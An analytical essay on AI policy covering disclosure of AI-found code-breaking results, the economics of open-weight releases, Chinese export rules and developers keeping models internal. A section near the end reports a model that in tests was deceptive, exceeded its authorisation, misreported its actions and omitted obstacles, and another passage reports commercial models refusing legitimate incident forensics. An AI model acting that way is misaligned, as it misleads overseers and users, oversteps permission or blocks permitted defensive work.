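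Outside experts could reduce this conflict of interest without publishing the method. CIRG's members saw Anthropic's lattice results two weeks early and could tell the public how serious the results were. The group now asks AI companies to share what they tried, which ciphers they couldn't break and how much effort they spent on each. Experts with the same access to the undisclosed findings could say whether the warning was proportionate. The companies and the government could also agree in advance on a publication date, as security researchers do when they give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw. A cipher would need years instead of days, but a date would prevent the kind of secrecy GCHQ maintained for two decades after RSA was public.

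### Keeping a result secret and keeping a model secret

A developer can cut off access to a hosted model or block some of its abilities, but it cannot take back a mathematical result from someone who has understood the proof. A result may fit on a few pages, which makes it easier to steal than a file of weights, and CBS News notes that hackers could steal such discoveries from AI companies. Cloudflare's briefing shows that knowledge of the December findings, or at least of their importance, had already spread beyond the companies that made them.

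Keeping the result secret is also not enough if the public can use the model that found it, because a customer could give it the same problem. A developer that wants to protect a code-breaking discovery therefore has to withhold the model as well, or train it to refuse such work. Refusals would obstruct cryptographers who test ciphers, much as Fable 5's safeguards obstructed people who repair software. They would also stop protecting the discovery once someone released a similarly capable model with open weights.

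## Open-weight models and why developers give them away or stop

Since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, developers have repeatedly published the weights of models that perform nearly as well as the best closed ones. They pay to train these models and then let even their competitors use them. They do this mostly for commercial reasons, several of which weaken as models become more valuable and more expensive to train.

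### What a developer gains by publishing weights

The most common commercial reason to give a model away is to sell something else. A company that owns a scarce product gains when the things people use with it become cheap. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares AI with the software industry of the 1990s, when free web-server programs helped create the commercial internet and so raised demand for paid databases and cloud computing. NVIDIA now publishes its Nemotron models and sells the chips that run them. Google publishes the small Gemma models and charges for its closed Gemini models.

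This reason can still hold if the model becomes more valuable, because a better free model brings in more customers for the paid product. Rising training costs are a bigger problem. Stanford's AI Index put the computing cost of training Meta's Llama 3.1 at about $170 million. A company that earns $50 billion a year from its main business would recover that amount if giving the model away raised those earnings by about 0.34% for a year. To recover the cost of a $10 billion model, it would need a 20% rise, and it would probably prefer to charge for the model.

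Publishing a model's weights also forces down the price of competitors' models. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Other companies could host R1 too, so competition kept its price close to the cost of renting the chips. The tactic suits a developer that is behind and has little revenue to lose, but a developer that catches up would be undercutting its own sales.

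Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, was close to that position in July 2026. Its Kimi K3 ranked third on a widely used index of model capability, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol but far more than DeepSeek had charged for R1. It still published the weights, eleven days after it began selling hosted access, according to Commey. Few customers could run K3 themselves, because Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips. Cloud companies could host it, but Moonshot probably lost little business to them at first, because it had so many customers that it paused new subscriptions within days.

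Recruitment is another reason to release models. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, observes that researchers like to work where they can publish, because publishing builds their reputation with other employers. The most talented young researchers have the most to gain. But this reason applies more to publishing papers than to releasing weights, and a company with a valuable secret can pay researchers enough to keep it.

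A developer may also hope that its model will become the standard on which others build. Outsiders then write tools for it and find its faults without pay. But customers can leave easily. Taboga cites a start-up, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. A developer therefore has to keep publishing competitive models, each more expensive than the last, for its models to remain the standard.

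### Meta's changes of course

Meta was the leading American advocate of open weights. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, along with Llama 3.1. He wrote that publishing models would undercut the revenue of a company like OpenAI but not Meta's, because selling access to models was not Meta's business. Meta earns its money from advertising. He also complained that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and he did not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way.

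Meta offered customers lower costs and control over their own data. It said developers could run Llama 3.1 on their own machines for about half the cost of using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Zuckerberg also responded to the argument that publishing models would help China. He thought Chinese spies would probably steal closed models anyway, so secrecy would mainly deprive universities, small companies and allies of access.

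A year later Zuckerberg was more cautious. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a July 2025 letter, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. On an earnings call that week, he gave two other reasons for hesitating: some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to use, and publishing them might mainly help competitors.

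In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, its first model under its new AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and kept the weights closed (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*). Wang had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy*, which recommended keeping the most dangerous capabilities from terrorists, so he may have taken the safety argument seriously. But Meta was also spending far more on AI than in 2024 and had more reason to want a return from the models themselves.

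Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer. According to the Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*, Zuckerberg also urged the United States to lower barriers to open models. Meta used to argue for openness in general, but now it decides model by model. This lets it keep outside developers interested while withholding the weights that would help competitors most. Its releases are also consistent with a policy of closing only dangerous models, and outsiders can't tell which policy Meta follows unless it publishes its criteria for releasing weights.

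The public can still use a closed-weight model through a hosted service, so Meta's change is weak evidence about whether the public will lose access to the best models. But it affects how long a government could keep an ability exclusive, since fewer companies would be giving comparable models away.

### Why Chinese developers publish

By July 2026, Chinese companies made nearly all the up-to-date open-weight language models, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* They publish partly because many foreign customers do not trust them. Chinese law can require a company to cooperate with state intelligence, so a European bank may not want to send its data to a Chinese company's server. If the bank downloads the weights, it can keep its data on its own machines. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says Chinese developers gained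 trust and worldwide use this way but gave up some revenue.

Publishing weights also suits developers that are short of chips. American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, which makes it hard for them to host a popular model worldwide. Once they publish the weights, foreign cloud companies can run the model on their own chips.

Judging by Taboga's figures, the strategy seems to have partly worked. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among models, the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64% of the text in one week of January 2025 but 23% in one week of July 2026. OpenRouter attracts customers who compare prices, so the shift is probably smaller elsewhere. Still, use of the four companies' closed models grew almost fortyfold in that time. Open models seem to have taken much of the market's growth without shrinking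 the closed developers' business.

A free model may do the most harm to other developers that sell little besides their own models. Shares in Zhipu, also called Z.ai, fell 35% over the days when investors reacted to Kimi K3, and shares in MiniMax fell 17%. Xiaomi, which publishes open models but makes its money from phones and other devices, rose 4%. Taboga warns that other news also moved markets that week, including the conflict between the United States and Iran, but the pattern fits his argument that companies with something else to sell can best afford to give models away. Developers without another business may be the first that have to stop publishing their models, because they need to make money from them.

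Open weights also give the Chinese state influence. A 2025 government plan calls for international open-source communities and for helping poorer countries build up their AI. Countries that cannot train a frontier model can fall back on Chinese weights if they lose access to American models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, recommend Chinese weights as one hedge after the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off users in allied countries. But they find that relying on these weights carries more political risk than people assume, because Beijing can stop the next model from leaving China.

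### What Beijing restricts

Until the autumn of 2026, the Chinese government mostly left open releases alone, though it had the power to limit them. In a speech in July, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi also called for AI to be secure and controllable in the same speech, and that Chinese policy routinely demands both. Citing unnamed sources, The Straits Times reported in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) that the Commerce Ministry was already discussing limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai that month.

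On 16 October the ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. For large models, the proposed licence requirement covers weights, source code and training methods. A model would qualify if it met any one of three conditions:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ calculations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights;
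- it ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, use or safety.

ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, and that the largest training runs used about a fifth of that amount. Four models, including Kimi K3, had passed the second. The third is much vaguer because the draft does not specify whose rankings count.

The proposal has generous exceptions, so it may not end Chinese open-weight releases at the frontier. The rules would not cover technology that is already public, and the government plans to license open-source exports automatically, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through websites and other hosted services, the kind of access that Washington's June order had cut off.

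Companies must now register before they transfer any of the listed technologies abroad. This requirement took effect at once, and *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide to the changes by the Beijing law firm JT&N, distinguishes it from the licences still under discussion. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) relays a state-linked account's announcement that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release by 22 October, so the first known applications went through within a week. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026), and JT&N still called it a draft on 17 November.

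Chinese officials justify the rules by citing both the dangers of AI and its value. The ministry cited the risk that criminals or hostile groups would attack critical infrastructure, and the draft would ban exports of AI made for such attacks. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, instead emphasises keeping core technology in the country. The automatic licences serve neither aim well, since publishing weights makes them available to both criminals and competitors. They make more sense if Beijing mainly wants a record of what leaves and the power to refuse later. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, similarly reads the proposal as a demonstration that Beijing can cut off the supply.

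Companies changed their behaviour before the rules were final. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models in the autumn, and that Alibaba introduced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Alibaba may have decided this for business reasons rather than because of the government. It had already kept its best model closed in the spring, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai went on publishing theirs, which Transpacifica took as a sign of company strategy. Alibaba also has a large cloud business that can charge for a closed model.

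The draft may even speed up some releases. It exempts weights that are already public, so a developer whose large model is nearly ready has a reason to publish before the rules take effect.

### Openness and races

Bostrom's 2016 paper was an early attempt to work out whether openness in AI is good for the world. He wrote mainly about publishing source code and research, before open weights became a major issue. So his argument about races to develop AI applies most directly when developers publish their methods as well as their weights, as DeepSeek did for R1.

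In the short term he expects openness to do more good than harm, because copying software costs almost nothing and more people can use what already exists. The long-term effect on progress is less clear. Companies may invest less if they can't profit from their discoveries, but they also duplicate less of each other's work.

He worries most that openness would leave the leading developers closer together in the last stage before superintelligence. Suppose a developer has a working system and needs six more months to make it safe. It can take that time if it is a year ahead, but if competitors are right behind, pausing means giving up the lead, perhaps to someone less careful. A close race also discourages any safety measure that makes a system slower or less capable. With his six-month figure, open models that lag by four months would match the leader's system two months before the safety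 work was finished.

A model in one of his footnotes shows why secrecy favours large organisations. Suppose an AI system needs three separate ideas, and a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each within a given time. The chance of finding all three is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. A group of ten that shares ideas internally has a 65% chance of finding each and about a 28% chance of finding all three. The group has ten times as many people but is 276 times as likely to succeed. If everyone publishes, the lone researcher starts with the same ideas as the group, and the advantage of size shrinks to roughly ten to one.

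One of OpenAI's founding aims was to prevent a few organisations from controlling advanced AI, and openness could do this. Bostrom accepts this benefit but thinks having many independent developers is also dangerous. If some future technology makes attack much easier than defence, the chance that somebody uses it rises with the number of people who have it. He also does not expect many AI systems to keep each other in check, because open development might lead them all to share the same flaw.

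He also sees benefits for safety. Outsiders may notice risks that a company's staff would rather ignore. And if developers expect to share the benefits even when they lose the race, they have less reason to rush. He concludes that publishing safety methods and goals is probably good, while publishing code and science may increase the risk of catastrophe. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today could reasonably disagree, since faster progress might save many of them.

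Openness also affects whether a government takes over AI development. Bostrom expects that telling the public what AI can do makes a takeover more likely, because officials can see when to act. He expects publishing the technology itself to have the opposite effect, because there is less left to seize and more of the technology is abroad.

### Who is delayed by withholding

While Bostrom examines how openness affects developers, Commey examines how it affects attackers and defenders once a model exists. He assumes a developer has a model useful to both and compares four policies by their total effect on society. If the developer withholds the model, sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can look for a substitute, and so can defenders, who are spread across many organisations. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get.

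| Policy | Who gets the model | Welfare score with baseline assumptions | Share of tested assumptions under which it does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Users of a hosted or restricted service | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Defenders first | Selected defenders, then everyone | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | Everyone at once | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | Everyone at once | −1.955 | 6.8% |

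Higher scores are better, but the scores have no natural unit. The percentages come from 2,048 combinations of invented assumptions, so they are not probabilities. Widening the range of assumptions brings controlled access almost level with safeguarded open weights. The paper's account of what the answer depends on is more useful than these figures.

Commey assumes each group has a constant chance per unit of time of finding an adequate substitute by any route, including theft, distillation and another company's release. If the rate is λ a year, the average wait is 1/λ years and the chance of having a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). For example, if the rate is 2 for adversaries and 0.5 for defenders, adversaries wait six months on average and defenders wait two years.

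| | Adversaries | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per year | 2 | 0.5 |
| Average wait for a substitute | 6 months | 2 years |
| Chance of having one after a year of withholding | 86% | 39% |
| Increase in that chance if the developer publishes at once | 14 points | 61 points |

In this example, withholding mostly delays the defenders. The general condition is simple. Restriction gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders whenever their rate is higher, however small the difference. To measure the advantage, Commey counts earlier access as worth more than later access, using a discount rate ρ. A group's total discounted time with the capability is then

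**λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)]**

With his baseline ρ of 0.35, adversaries in the example get 2.43 discounted years and defenders 1.68, a difference of about nine months. His own baseline rates of 0.95 and 0.70 give a difference of only about two months.

This does not settle whether to publish. If the model in the example is five times as useful to an adversary as to a defender, releasing it raises the adversary's expected capability by 0.68 and the defender's by 0.61. Opportunistic attackers may gain the most, because they had almost no chance of finding a substitute. The developer also can't withdraw the weights if the release turns out to be a mistake. Defenders gain nothing until they turn the model's output into working repairs.

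Commey combines these considerations in a threshold. First, imagine that adversaries could never find a substitute, and measure how much better control would be than release. Then divide that advantage by the total harm adversaries would do if they had the model from the start. Call the result θ. If it lies between 0 and 1, release becomes better than control once the adversaries' rate exceeds

**λ\* = ρθ / (1 − θ)**

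With ρ at 0.35 and θ at 0.5, the threshold is 0.35 a year, so release is better if adversaries would find a substitute within 2.9 years on average. If θ is 0.75, release is better only if they would find one within about 11 months on average. When θ is 1 or more, release isn't justified however quickly they would find a substitute, because opportunistic misuse or irreversible harm outweighs everything else. When θ is zero or less, release is better even if they would never find one.

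Giving defenders the model first can avoid part of this dilemma, but only if they finish their repairs before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. At Commey's baseline rates, defenders take about five months on average to deploy protection, so a nine-week head start, the time between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, would succeed about a third of the time. If deployment takes two years on average and adversaries need only three months, even an unlimited head start would succeed one time in nine.

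The model's weakest assumption here is that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. When Moonshot publishes an open-weight model, both can download it on the same day. As more substitutes come from open-weight releases, adversaries and defenders should find them at closer to the same rate, which weakens the case that withholding favours adversaries. Defenders may still be slower if their employers or governments forbid Chinese models.

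The response to the Hugging Face break-in supports Commey's concern about defenders. The company's staff tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but the models refused, apparently because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work on their own machines with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The case shows that a safeguard can obstruct a victim during an attack, though a single case can't show how often this happens.

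Commey also explains why a company's choice may differ from the best one for society. A developer that sells hosted access may restrict its models too much, because it profits from restriction and gains little from the security work outsiders might have done. If a developer publishes to hurt a competitor, it may release too much, since most of the harm from misuse falls on others.

### The lag between open and closed models

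How long a state can keep a capability to itself depends heavily on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI puts the average lag for 2026 at about four months. On hacking tasks, the AI Security Institute found in July that the leading open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months in its tests from January to September 2025. Commey cautions that the evidence on longer attacks comes from only a few simulations.

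A joint British and American test of Kimi K3, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe, shows how the gap varies by task. On the 32-step simulated attack described earlier, K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps and finished six or seven times. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, averaged 16 in the institute's earlier tests, so K3 was roughly five months behind on this measure. It was much further behind at building complete attacks on a browser component, failing all 41 tasks while the best closed models averaged 20 successes. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models.

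Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, may explain part of this pattern. The trained model learns what to do when everything goes well, but not necessarily how to recover from its own mistakes. If it has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, Taboga's formula gives a 63% chance of at least one in 100 steps. It could therefore do well on short tests but still do badly on long attacks. Moonshot denies that distillation produced K3's gains.

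The lag may now grow. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because American developers had become better at blocking distillation. A US rule that took effect on 19 November also limits Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses that access completely. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that blocking distillation would have an effect sooner, while the chip rule would do more to slow the next generation of models. These restrictions can delay future open models, but they don't affect weights that are already public.

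A state with a four-month lead would gain almost as much from releasing a model as from withholding it. Under the invented values in the earlier decision rule, withholding a harmless model for a four-month lead is worth 40 and releasing it is worth 36. The state would also lose part of those months to testing the model and teaching its staff to use it.

The open-weight lag measures how soon anyone can download a similar model, but a rival government may have one sooner. China's security services could ask a Chinese developer for a model before it publishes the weights, or for one it never publishes. The lag is therefore a better guide to how long a state can keep a capability from criminals and small countries than to how long it can keep it from its main rival.

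The opposing view is that a lead of a few months can be enough. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days. A government that could break into an enemy's networks during a confrontation of that length would not care that criminals might be able to do the same a few months later. It also wouldn't need to predict when the crisis would come, because if it kept each new model for four months before releasing it, it would always have a better model than the public. Its lead would be even more valuable if AI sped up research as much as *AI 2027* imagines.

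This is a good argument for short delays and for keeping particular methods of attack secret. It is less convincing as an argument for withholding whole models, because every hospital and software company would permanently work with tools four months out of date, in return for an advantage the state might never use. The advantage also has to be in the right skill. K3's results suggest that a state could keep an edge in building complex attacks for longer than in general ability, so it could release most of a model's abilities and still have that edge in a crisis.

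## Models kept for the developer's own use

A company that gives a model away hopes to earn more from something else, such as chips or advertising. For the same reason, a developer could keep its best model in-house and use it to outcompete companies in other industries. Developers have so far sold their best models because it was profitable, but they would start to withhold them if a good enough model earned more through their own use than through sales.

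### The argument for using a model instead of selling it

Developers sell access to their models by the token through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. In Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz argues that they may stop selling access to their best models. He thinks a developer with a long lead should sell its model because it can charge a large markup, while developers with equally good models can't charge much for them and should compete on the products they build with them. He puts OpenAI and Anthropic somewhere in between, with a narrow lead, so they might do best to keep their newest models to themselves and build products that competitors with older models can't match.

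Kantrowitz sees early signs of this in Claude Code and Claude Design, two products that Anthropic built on its own models, and in OpenAI's decision to put its programming tool Codex into ChatGPT. But customers can still give the models instructions through these products, so the public still has access to them. If a developer reserved its newest model for such products, software companies that buy API access would lose out. The developer would withhold the model from everyone only if it sold finished work, such as a complete accounting program, and let no outsider use the model itself.

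The argument for selling finished work instead of access to a model is several years old and is based on price. When OpenAI charged $0.002 for 1,000 tokens of GPT-3.5, a ten-token line of code cost $0.00002. A programmer who charged $100 an hour and wrote 400 lines in an eight-hour day cost $2 a line, or 100,000 times as much. GPT-3.5 couldn't do the programmer's whole job, but the owner of a model that could would keep far more of that difference by selling software than by selling tokens. Keeping the model private would also prevent strangers from using it to commit crimes and competitors from training on its answers. Developers might therefore keep a model private for either safety or profit.

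Finance and medicine might pay even better. A developer whose model analyzed company announcements faster than anyone else's could trade on them before prices adjusted, and one whose model found a promising molecule could patent it. Anthropic has already bought a biotechnology company, Coefficient Bio, though a developer can look for drugs and still sell its models.

Kantrowitz is right that competition makes selling access less attractive, but at the typical lead release is still worth more than withholding. His claim about narrow leads seems to contradict the decision rule given earlier, in which a short lead favoured release, because that rule fixed the income from release at 4 a month, whereas close competitors can push down the price of access. If they reduce that income to 1 a month, the shortest lead at which withholding earns more than release falls from three and a third months to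 20/(10 − 1), or about 2.2 months. The typical lead is only about seven weeks, which makes withholding worth about 16 and release about 22.

His plan also takes time. Few companies can build a rival to a large business program and win customers for it in seven weeks, and after that, competitors can build with an equally good model. The plan works better if customers stay with whichever product they choose first, or if a company's lead over its competitors is longer in internal models than in the models they sell.

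### How information loses value when more people have it

The argument about trading is better supported, because economists have studied when to sell information and when to use it. Suppose a trader learns that a share priced at $10 is worth $12. She buys, and her purchases push up the price. If nine other traders know the same thing and buy too, the price reaches $12 sooner, and the ten together earn less than she would have earned alone. Anyone watching the price also learns part of what they know.

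*A monopolistic market for information* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 1986) examines the sale of information to traders. Each buyer's trades reduce the information's value to the others, so the seller may earn more by adding errors to it before selling. A developer that sells a weaker model and keeps the stronger one is doing something similar. *Selling and Trading on Information in Financial Markets* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 1988) examines the choice between selling information and trading on it. One reason to sell is that an owner who can't afford a large loss can't make full use of the information alone.

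An example with invented numbers shows why a developer might treat two abilities of the same model differently.

| What the model provides | People who have it | Worth to each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trading signal | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| A trading signal | 2 | 30 | 60 |
| A trading signal | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| A programming tool | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| A programming tool | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |

The owner of the signal should keep it, because it is worth 100 if only the owner uses it and two buyers would pay at most 60 in total. The owner of the programming tool should sell it to everyone. A general model provides both, so a developer that kept the model to protect the signal would give up as much as 10,000 to keep 100. Leaving aside the cost of serving customers, keeping the model would make sense only if exclusive use of the signal were a hundred times as valuable.

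The loss from sharing a signal may also be smaller than in this example. In a standard model that grew out of the economist Albert Kyle's work, *n* traders with the same information have a combined profit proportional to √n/(n + 1). If one trader would earn 100, two would earn 94 in total, or 47 each, and ten would earn 57 in total. The first trader's profit falls by the same amount whether the second trader buys the signal or finds it independently, so keeping a model secret doesn't protect a developer from a rival that builds its own.

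How much a seller can charge therefore depends heavily on whether the customers compete with each other. *Information Sale and Competition* weighs the direct benefit of better decisions against the effects that customers have on one another in their own markets. A trading firm might lose most of its benefit from an AI model when a rival buys the same one. But even in finance, the most profitable strategy can be to sell identical information to everyone, as Reuters did with its screens. *Information Sellers in Financial Markets* finds this in markets where traders deal with each other separately instead of through a central exchange.

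An owner who expects to have more information to sell later has another reason to keep it. Cespa, in *Information Sales and Insider Trading with Long-lived Information*, compares a seller of information with the maker of a durable good, who competes against her own later sales. Buyers who expect more information soon will pay less today. An insider who trades on the information avoids this problem and has more control over how fast it spreads. AI developers who sell access face a similar problem, because customers know that a better or cheaper model will arrive within months. Cespa also finds that prices reflect more information when someone sells it than when an insider trades on it, so an owner who does better by keeping information can leave everyone else less well informed.

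### Unreleased models in mathematics

There is good evidence that developers have models the public can't use. OpenAI says in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that it began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. Eleven days later, it claimed in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that the model had settled whether smooth fluid motion can break down, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. By 21 September, it was claiming solutions to more than 100 long-standing problems.

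On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took about three hours of computing at the level of its ChatGPT Pro service. OpenAI also published computer-checkable versions of many proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI said it was working to release the model responsibly but gave no date.

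OpenAI withheld the model but published its results, whereas a trader would keep a valuable signal secret. In late October it published more, including a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption that some computing problems have no fast solution. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* notes that, if the disproof is right, better algorithms might be possible in several fields. OpenAI also said it would not seek academic credit for its models' discoveries. These choices are hard to reconcile with a plan to profit from exclusive knowledge, but OpenAI gave up very little, because most theorems have no buyers and publishing them advertises the model. Outsiders also see only the results a company chooses to publish, and by December both OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly had unpublished code-breaking findings.

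The Navier–Stokes result led to the kind of dispute we would expect from Kantrowitz's argument, in which a developer with a better private model competes with its own customers. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) summarises a complaint by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. He and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster says OpenAI started its own attempt only after hearing about their work. He asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on their Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data but, he says, didn't answer the question about training.

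OpenAI says that rumours on 1 September, along with the new model's performance, prompted it to try every open Millennium problem. Its agents finished this one four days later. Rumours played a part in both accounts, and neither establishes that OpenAI used the mathematicians' drafts. Still, customers have a reason to worry about what they type into a company's model if the company keeps a better one for itself. A drug company with an unpublished molecule would worry more than a mathematician. Keeping the best model can therefore reduce customers' trust, and with it the company's income from the models it still sells.

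Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) also mentions an unreleased research version of Claude in its account of Anthropic's mathematical results. Unreleased versions produced the lattice papers in November. These reports don't show that Anthropic intends to keep such models unreleased permanently.

In several cases, developers have kept a model internal only temporarily. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results in August from an internal version of Astra, and the company began selling GPT-6 Astra in September. A year earlier, AI Frontiers had pointed to an OpenAI model that performed at gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition and would stay unreleased for months.

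### How far the public is behind

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project guessed that companies typically have a frontier capability for three to nine months before announcing it. The known gaps from 2026 are shorter. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after its staff began using it, though the public waited another nine weeks for Fable 5. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result less than two weeks after it began training the model. These cases may be misleading, because outsiders cannot count the models that companies never mentioned.

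A lag of a few months matters more if progress speeds up. *Model access for third-parties*, a post from July 2026, predicts that public models will be three to six months behind the best internal ones. It combines that lag with a forecast of how much AI will speed up software research. In the table below, a value of 84 means researchers work 84 times as fast as they would without AI.

| Forecast date | With the newest internal model | With a model 3 months older | With a model 6 months older |
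|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | About 2 | About 1.5 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 |

One forecast, which assumes explosive AI progress, is that a company's staff would work less than 50% faster than outsiders with a three-month-old model in June 2028, but about twenty times as fast by May 2029. According to the post that presents the forecast, it probably exaggerates the gap, because outsiders mostly do other kinds of work. The calculation explains why some people who dismiss the argument about trading still expect companies to keep for themselves models that can do AI research. A trading signal earns money once, while faster research can also lengthen the lead that makes withholding a model worthwhile.

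On 17 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which its staff had already been using. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), it was the company's first public model to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to help build better AI. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes passages from the card that also mention stronger protections against distillation. OpenAI seems to have preferred selling the model with obstacles to copying over keeping it secret. That decision would be harder for a model that could replace the researchers entirely, but nobody has had to make it yet.

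### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Its stated reason was the model's behaviour, not that the model was too valuable to sell. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done.

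In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not report its actions accurately. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model tried to use outside tools even where this could create safety risks. One improvement was that it gave up less often when a task became hard.

These faults are dangerous in a model that works without supervision, but they also make it a worse product, because a business can't rely on an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. Safety and ordinary quality control were therefore both reasons to withhold the model, and neither has to do with keeping a valuable capability exclusive. If OpenAI had wanted to keep its most capable Astra for itself, it probably would not have released a more capable successor seven weeks later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils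 New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says OpenAI had used the time to establish stronger safeguards.

OpenAI had not solved every problem by the time of the release. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) also reports Jain's remark that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. If the bar for internal use is lower, staff can keep using a model that did not meet the bar for release.

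### Why selling still pays

Developers' reported revenue from customers is large but unaudited. *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion a year later. In September 2026, Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion. Reuters, citing a single source, reported in August that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Annualized revenue projects a recent period's sales over a full year, so it can overstate what a company will receive, and it doesn't subtract the cost of serving customers.

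Revenue growth shows that customers want the models. It doesn't show that selling them earns more than keeping them would, because nobody knows what the companies would have earned by using the models themselves. But a developer that kept its models would have to earn a lot to match the revenue from selling them. Suppose all the world's trading firms together earn $200 billion a year from trading. To replace $65 billion of revenue, a developer would need to take about a third of that, while competing with firms that already have data, fast connections and traders. The larger its share of the market, the more its own trades would move prices against it.

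A developer that kept its newest model to itself could still earn some revenue by selling older ones, but it would lose any customers who switched to a competitor's newer model. That threat is immediate, since OpenAI advertised GPT-6.2 Astra as better than Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost.

Developers also need the money soon. AI Frontiers put the cost of a frontier training run at close to $1 billion in August 2025, and companies have to pay for the next model before the last one has earned back its cost. A new drug, by contrast, often takes more than ten years to develop, and most of that time goes to patient trials that a better model can't skip. Investors might wait if they believed the profits would be large enough. But by mid-November 2026 Anthropic was days from its planned stock market debut and OpenAI was raising money at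 a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Kantrowitz concedes in Big Technology that keeping the best models to themselves would probably destroy the companies' API revenue, which would be a serious problem for a business about to sell shares.

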